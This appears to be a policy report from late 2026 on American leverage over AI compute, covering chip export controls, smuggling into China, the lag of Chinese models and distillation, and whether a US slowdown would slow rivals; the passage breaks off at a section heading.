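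H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, not memory, networking or software. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Chinese chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, since Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap. Even with the highest smuggling estimate, the five American companies have more than five times as much compute as China.

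### Which governments can say no

An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone can train a model on it, and more than one government can interfere with most of those stages.

American companies design nearly all the leading chips outside China. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) credits Nvidia with about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of the computing capacity. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. The US government can therefore block sales of these chips without other countries' help.

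The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. It prints the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and joins it to memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats TSMC's advanced wafers, its packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three critical inputs. Taiwan's government can stop exports from the island, and the US government can use the foreign direct product rule to restrict what TSMC makes for foreign customers.

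**Lithography.** TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them and has not allowed any to go to China. The United States presses for this restriction and also has legal power over the exports, because the machines contain American technology. Epoch AI expects that without these machines SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will get no further than chips of the 5-nanometer class before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

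An AI chip's processor sits idle unless memory can supply it with data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The South Korean and US governments can therefore both block sales, and US export rules list this kind of memory separately.

The host country can block a data center, and so can Washington if the operator is American. Washington may also have attached conditions to the chips when it licensed their export.

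The United States is the only government with some authority at every stage, but at several stages it needs a partner that could withhold things American companies also need.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington its authority over chips that never enter the United States, by treating some foreign-made goods as if they were American. For advanced chips it has two main tests:

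1. **The product.** The chip is the direct result of listed American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose main equipment is. It must also exceed certain performance limits.
2. **The destination.** The chip is going to a place that the rule covers. For advanced chips, this now means anywhere in the world.

If a chip meets both tests, a foreign seller needs an American license whenever a seller in California would. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers Chinese-designed chips that TSMC makes as well as Nvidia's chips.

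To enforce the rule abroad, Washington relies on what the foreign company stands to lose, since it cannot send police into a Taiwanese factory. TSMC needs American tools, software and customers, so the threat of losing them is serious. A Chinese factory that has already lost access to American suppliers has much less reason to obey.

The manufacturer also has to know who its customer is. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, TSMC made many of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, although Huawei had been on an American blacklist since 2019. Under a later rule, chipmakers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), in November the government narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, and the options now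 depend on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

### Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed under the limits. In October 2023, BIS tightened the rules to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. BIS also began requiring licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which complied with the new limits.

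#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

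The rule also covered model weights for the first time. Exporters would have needed a license for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them.

The weight control never took effect in practice. Companies and allied governments protested against the rule as a whole, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 and deleted the category for model weights. The control would have applied to sending weights abroad, so American companies could still have trained any model at home. The government has since restricted foreign access to models in other ways, including through its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

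#### The H20 and H200 decisions

By April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Trump administration then required a license for the chip, which cut off official sales. It relented in July, but by then Beijing had doubts about American chips and restricted imports of the H20.

Much the same happened with the H200, a much more powerful chip. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licenses with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American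 customers. The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing began to admit limited numbers of the chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside mainland China.

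Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 is rated for about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that stockpile roughly equals Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

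#### The rules in December 2026

The latest major rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies export controls to renting chips as well as selling them. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of compute to a company headquartered in China.

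"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 is rated at just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit may face restrictions on future supplies if they don't get a license by February 2027.

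The main rules in force in early December 2026 were:

- BIS reviews sales of the H200 to China case by case and presumes that it will refuse more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.
- Chinese-owned companies need a license to receive advanced chips in any country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 in which BIS reminded exporters of this.
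- Data centers need a license to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, except for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license because of the risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
- No export category specifically covers model weights.

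In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing that others had written the rule, naming the Treasury and the National Security Council. Decisions about chips now seem to come from well above the agency that administers them.

Congress may soon take away some of that discretion. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whatever the president wanted. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether smugglers had diverted them. Rehman, who disclaims any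 legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that smugglers could prepare for "periodic" inspections, so inspectors would need to arrive at random or at very short notice.

### What the controls have done to China's supply

Huawei's low output is the clearest evidence that the controls work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, also does only about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the high end of the estimated range, it would be 6%.

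Comparing Nvidia with Huawei understates the gap between the United States and China, because Nvidia is not the only American supplier. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips it makes with Google that had the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s. That is more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result with deliberately generous assumptions. Even if Huawei could make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the paper estimates that its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. Both estimates rely on incomplete information about Chinese factories, but the conclusion would change only if Huawei were making many times more than either assumes.

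Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so the whole gap can't be attributed to them. But Huawei's worst shortages are of what the United States and its allies withhold, which is evidence that the controls have had an effect. Memory is currently the tightest constraint. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found Korean memory and Taiwanese logic dies, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

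As Chinese factories make more memory, weak logic chips become the larger problem. Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei also plans to stack logic circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip to use this method is not due until 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to do something similar. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, blames controls on chipmaking equipment for Huawei's inability to produce at scale.

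As critics predicted, the controls have also helped Huawei, which in the year to April 2026 overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. A guaranteed home market gives Huawei money and customers that help it improve. Supporters reply that Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway, and Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s in Hong Kong suggests they are at least partly right.

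#### How much smuggling there has been

Smugglers have made up some of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that they moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smugglers would have supplied more of China's AI compute than legal sales and domestic factories combined.

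The researchers reached this estimate in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations to count chips that went missing from legal supply chains. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent much of it on to China. The known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers then adjusted for possibly false claims and undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. The second method estimates how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how much each sold, which gives about 700,000.

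The two results roughly agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip leaves one market and enters the other. But both rely on journalists and prosecutors, and some cases appear in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers allow for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports a more recent and higher figure: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If that figure covers whole data centers with a mix of chips like OpenAI's, it equals about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

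Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to China but has little effect on the worldwide balance of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled computing power is comparable to what one American developer, xAI, had at the time. Whether the chip shortage has kept Chinese models behind depends on how well Chinese developers use the chips they have.

### Where American control is weakest

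The controls govern who gets new chips, so their strength depends on how fast the world's stock is growing. New AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at that rate, a country that holds 10% of it and gets no more chips would hold about 4% a year later. If growth slowed, existing machines would keep their value for longer and the threat of withholding new ones would weaken. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding at their present pace beyond the next few years without an economic transformation, so this leverage may be temporary.

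#### Allied companies

TSMC, ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix could in principle use their position against the United States. If Taiwan stopped supplying Nvidia, no American factory could replace it soon. A cutoff would slow American AI more abruptly than most policies being discussed in Washington, but it would also ruin TSMC's business and endanger Taiwan's security, so the threat isn't very credible. China would suffer as well. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

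Allies are more likely to enforce the rules half-heartedly or refuse to support new ones. Their protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule. But no single ally could easily enable China to catch up. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply itself, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its logic chips are weak. Extreme ultraviolet machines would help China make better logic chips, but a factory would need years to learn to use them well. The most dangerous combination would be Korean memory and Taiwanese manufacturing, but Washington has strong legal powers and commercial leverage over both.

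The government seems to expect some resistance. Under the November rule, it may consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower trade status for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats work best if Washington rarely has to carry them out, because it needs the same countries as partners.

#### Data centers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy and want to become centers of AI. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The numbers are small compared with the world total, but both countries plan much larger projects.

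The United States has the most authority over these machines before they arrive. Chips for both countries need an export license, so Washington can set conditions on security and on who may use them. Once the machines are running, the host government controls the site. If that government broke the conditions, the United States could refuse new chips, spare parts and support, but it could not shut down the data center by legal order, as it could one in Virginia. The war with Iran has also added a physical risk. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment and slow data center construction.

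The Gulf states matter to the pace of AGI mainly if somebody there wants to train a frontier model against American wishes. Their projects currently depend on American chips and mostly on American partners. They would become a much bigger problem for Washington if they held a tenth of the world's compute and had another source of chips.

#### Companies moving abroad

An American developer facing strict limits at home might try to move abroad. Moving its headquarters would be much easier than moving its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from American cloud companies, and most of the machines are in the United States. Exporting them could require licenses, and the cloud companies would still be subject to American law.

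A company could instead build new data centers in a friendly country. Many allies can buy advanced chips without a license for each shipment, which leaves a gap in today's rules. Washington could close it quickly, because the November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list of those that need licenses. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore or Malaysia would also lose the exemption for American-owned companies.

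Researchers can move much more easily than data centers. A team that left with good ideas and a modest number of chips could help a foreign developer, and export controls on hardware would do little to stop it. Relocation therefore threatens US control of know-how more than US control of compute.

#### Renting chips from a distance

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in another country, subject to some checks on its identity and how it used the chips. The new rule has already affected this business. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that customers have delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them overseas.

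The rule leaves room for evasion. It applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the customer, so a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. The limit of about 760 H100s covers a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a company could rent smaller amounts in many unconnected places. Splitting up a large training run would be slow and awkward, but running finished models for customers would not. The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to police. Many of them now use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, and an inspector can't easily tell from the chips what they are calculating.

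### Figures that would show control slipping

Five estimates, all from Epoch AI, would give early warning.

| Figure | Latest estimate | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' share of AI compute | Just over 5% at the end of 2025 | A rise over several quarters |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026 | Any sustained rise |
| Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory compared with Huawei's | 73 times as much in 2026 | Well under 11 times as much by 2028 |
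| Compute smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 | Growth faster than that of the world's stock |
| Share of AI compute installed in the United States | 72% since 2022 | A fall as foreign-owned data centers grow elsewhere |

China's share of computing power could grow without Washington losing control. If Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China would gain about two thirds as much compute as Huawei is making in all of 2026, but the US government licensed those chips and could refuse to license the next batch. Washington could not limit supply this way if a Chinese company learned to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in quantity, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030.

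## How far Chinese and open-weight models depend on American ones

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, yet their best models are only months behind the American ones. They may be keeping up by learning from American models, or by doing good research that gets more out of limited compute. How much a US slowdown would slow them depends on how much they rely on each.

### Estimates of the capability lag

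The capability lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about nine months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, explains its method in the most detail. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. The test used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The method assigns each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)). CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then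 compared the trends in American and Chinese models' abilities over time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek had little chance to train for them. V4 did much better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, where it looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. But DeepSeek admitted in its own technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

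Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The seven-month figure is an average since 2023. Over that period, the lag has varied between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American. An average over that long is a poor guide to the gap today. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also put the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

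Lower estimates tend to come with less explanation. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but does not say how it was measured. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

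### Why a small score gap can hide a long lag

Other sources measure the gap in scores instead of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

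These figures are compatible with a lag of many months, because strong models all score close to 100% on easy tests even if their abilities differ. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat V4 by only 99% to 96% in a student mathematics contest, but by 78% to 44% at rewriting programs in another programming language. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. With that gap, V4 would solve a task about 99% of the time if GPT-5.5 solved it 99.9% of the time, but only about 7% of the time if GPT-5.5 solved it half the time.

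A percentage difference also means little on a scale without a natural zero. Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open and closed models, or 8 points on its index. That was only about 5% of a leading model's score, but about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A model's measured lag can depend on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with earlier American models on two indexes. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and about five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. That index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, but Epoch AI's takes more account of how hard each benchmark is. Mowshowitz adds in *On Kimi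 K3* that K3's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so K3 was probably not the sudden leap that the headlines described.

More recent evidence is mixed. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (Park 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind the best American model. K3 had also been three points behind in July. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that the gap "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent. A lag of four to eight months fits the better-documented estimates, and a claim of near parity needs more support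 than a ranking on one index.

The lag also differs from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between December 2026 and March 2027. That is about nine to 11 months after its release, although K3's lag at the time was only about five months. Mythos Preview was a large jump, and Chinese developers would need longer to make it than American ones had taken.

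### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3 within a week of its announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of task.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. The best American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious stage, being able to run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

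The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

K3's results in other fields were just as uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a website) but did poorly on the hardest mathematics problems. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

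| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rating from human preferences | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, full completions | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

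The cyber comparison has limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Full ability is the better measure of who is ahead in development, though. K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had nobody defending it.

AISI's wider tests suggest that open-weight models have been catching up on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this trend might not continue, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had seen. K3's failures on ExploitBench suggest that Moonshot had not matched those jumps by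 July. Three months later, a newer DeepSeek model came second overall on Artificial Analysis' cyber index, so the weakness may not have lasted long.

### Where Chinese progress comes from

Chinese developers can improve their models through their own research, published American research, distillation, and people who learned their skills elsewhere.

#### Their own research

Much of the evidence for original Chinese research is public. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) describes several methods that get more out of limited compute. DeepSeek developed a form of "sparse attention", which reduces the computing power and memory a model needs to relate different parts of a text to each other. Z.ai and other Chinese companies have adopted it. Chinese developers also rely heavily on models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and on storing weights at lower precision.

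Moonshot changed how information passes between a model's layers. Normally each layer adds its result to a running total. With "attention residuals", a layer can instead draw more on some earlier results than on others. In Moonshot's experiments, a model trained this way needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one.

These claims come from companies that want to look innovative, and Moonshot is planning to sell shares in Hong Kong. But the companies publish papers and release weights, so outsiders can check much of what they say. Chan also notes that American researchers recognize the work as original. A saving of 20% is still small next to the American advantage in chips, so Chinese developers would need many such improvements to make up for it.

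#### Published American research

Ideas also spread through papers and open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of software repositories, scientific papers and patents, found that Chinese developers made extensive use of American open models and that researchers at Chinese and American companies worked together. The study is by academics with no obvious commercial stake in the answer. But data on which models people use can't show how much slower Chinese progress would have been without the American ones.

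When an American company releases a model with a new ability, its rivals also learn that the ability is achievable and roughly where to look. Export controls cannot remove that knowledge, which scaling01 gives as one reason why catching up is easier than leading.

#### Distillation

The best-known evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic. It accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. All three companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also wants tighter export controls. But only they can see the traffic, and three separate reports make it likely that some distillation took place.

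The number of exchanges shows how much material the Chinese developers collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. Opinions differ on that. Chan told Congress that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, as saying that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Bakker works for one of K3's competitors and has no evident reason to flatter it. But he is judging from benchmark results, and nobody outside Moonshot knows what went into the training data.

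*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, objects that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Graylin agrees, and adds that the evidence would look one-sided even if everyone did it, because American companies host their models and can see who sends requests, while a Chinese company that has published its weights can't see who runs them. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and favors closer cooperation, but this point is sound regardless of motive.

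K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from American models may explain its weak cyber score. This is plausible because the public versions of those models have safeguards against cyber requests, so anyone copying them would collect few good examples. Distillation works less well as an explanation for mathematics, where K3 was also far behind, because American companies have no reason to block mathematical requests. A shortage of compute, or a decision to concentrate on coding, could explain both weaknesses.

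scaling01 also looked for distillation in the speed of progress. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could have caused this, but so could training for well-known tests, or the choice to track only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 found no sign that Chinese models would catch up.

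#### Talent

The evidence on researchers mostly shows how many China has. Chan cites Carnegie Endowment figures showing that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. Graylin says about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, and finds it hard to believe that a country with so many of them owes most of its progress to theft.

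Neither figure measures dependence on the United States. That would require counting the people who moved from American AI companies to Chinese ones and finding out what they worked on. An engineer who knows which expensive experiments failed could save a new employer months of work, and that knowledge rarely appears in papers. Hiring could therefore matter a great deal, but the evidence for it is weaker than for distillation.

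### What American companies take from Chinese models

Ideas also flow from China to the United States. In 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimization. A model answers the same question several times, and the training rewards answers that score better than the group's average. The method therefore doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. Nvidia later used it to train some of its open models. Companies that keep their models closed say less about their methods, so the full extent of the borrowing is unknown.

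Some American companies build directly on Chinese weights. Graylin recounts that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, presented Composer 2 as its own advanced model, though it had adapted the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chan says a growing number of Silicon Valley startups choose Chinese models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads.

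Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. One full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, but many businesses don't need the best model.

Official records probably understate how much American companies use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies work with these Chinese models. Jin's team suspects that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming them.

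Congress could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, or support American open models as an alternative. Under such a ban, most private companies and everyone abroad could still use Chinese models. These policies would make the United States less dependent on China, but China would rely on the United States almost as much as before.

American open models could also matter for pacing. If American developers held back new models, some of their customers would switch to Chinese ones, and a good American open model would give them less reason to switch.

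American dependence on Chinese models also gives Beijing some leverage. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital points out in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Western companies rely on each new Chinese release as a better starting point and a source of training data. If China stopped publishing its best models, products built on the old ones would keep working but gradually fall behind. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models.

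### Would followers slow down if they had less to copy?

Chinese developers almost certainly train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and this probably accounts for some of their progress. But they wouldn't necessarily lose all of that progress if they lost access to the outputs. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year, 6 of them from distillation. With nothing to replace distillation, they would improve by only 4. If the company used the freed engineers and chips to gain another 3 points through research or other sources of data, its models would improve by 7 points a year. That is 30% slower than before, even though distillation had accounted for 60% of the earlier progress.

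American companies also copy when they have alternatives. Cursor built on Kimi, a Chinese model, even though several American developers had the skills to train a comparable one from scratch. Its choice therefore doesn't show that American AI would stall without Kimi.

The effect of a slowdown might appear only after some delay. A developer several months behind could keep learning for a while from models that are already public, since a slowdown would not remove them. Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open models.

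On the other hand, Chinese dependence could be greater than the evidence of distillation suggests. Developers can use a stronger model to grade their own model's answers, which takes far fewer exchanges than collecting a set of training examples. They also gain from knowing which approaches American companies have found worthwhile. Without American companies in the lead, Chinese companies would have to use more of their compute on ideas that fail, and they have less compute to spare than their American rivals.

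### A measurement that would settle it

*America First* proposed measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. It would be more useful to compare a model that learned from American ones with the best model the same team could have built without them.

In an ideal experiment, a Chinese developer would train two models from the same starting point with the same total budget. One would learn from the outputs of American models. The other would not, and the team could spend the money and time this saved on different data or its own research. Testers would then compare the two on private benchmarks and convert the difference into months of progress. If a generation of models normally brought six months of progress, and the team working without American help achieved only four, its speed would be a third lower. The experiment would need to cover several generations,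 because the loss might shrink as the team learned to do without help, or grow as its models fell further behind.

A company would have little reason to run this experiment and even less reason to publish the results. The experiment would also be hard to control, because the open internet now contains a lot of text written by American models. Outside researchers could try a smaller version with open-weight models and published training methods, but the results might not hold for models as large as K3.

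The crackdown on distillation offers a rougher test. Since April 2026 the White House has issued a memorandum against the practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate their defenses. If these measures work, researchers can compare how fast Chinese models improved before and after them. They would need to allow for changes in chip supply, including the November limits on renting compute abroad. They would also need to measure Chinese progress on a fixed scale rather than by the lag behind American models, which could grow just because American companies sped up.

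## What would happen if the United States slowed down alone

Nobody has measured how much slower Chinese developers would be without American models to learn from, but a mathematical model can show what different answers would imply. The economist Li Gan (2026) built one in *Agreements Have a Clock* to calculate how long a leading country could stop before a rival caught up.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

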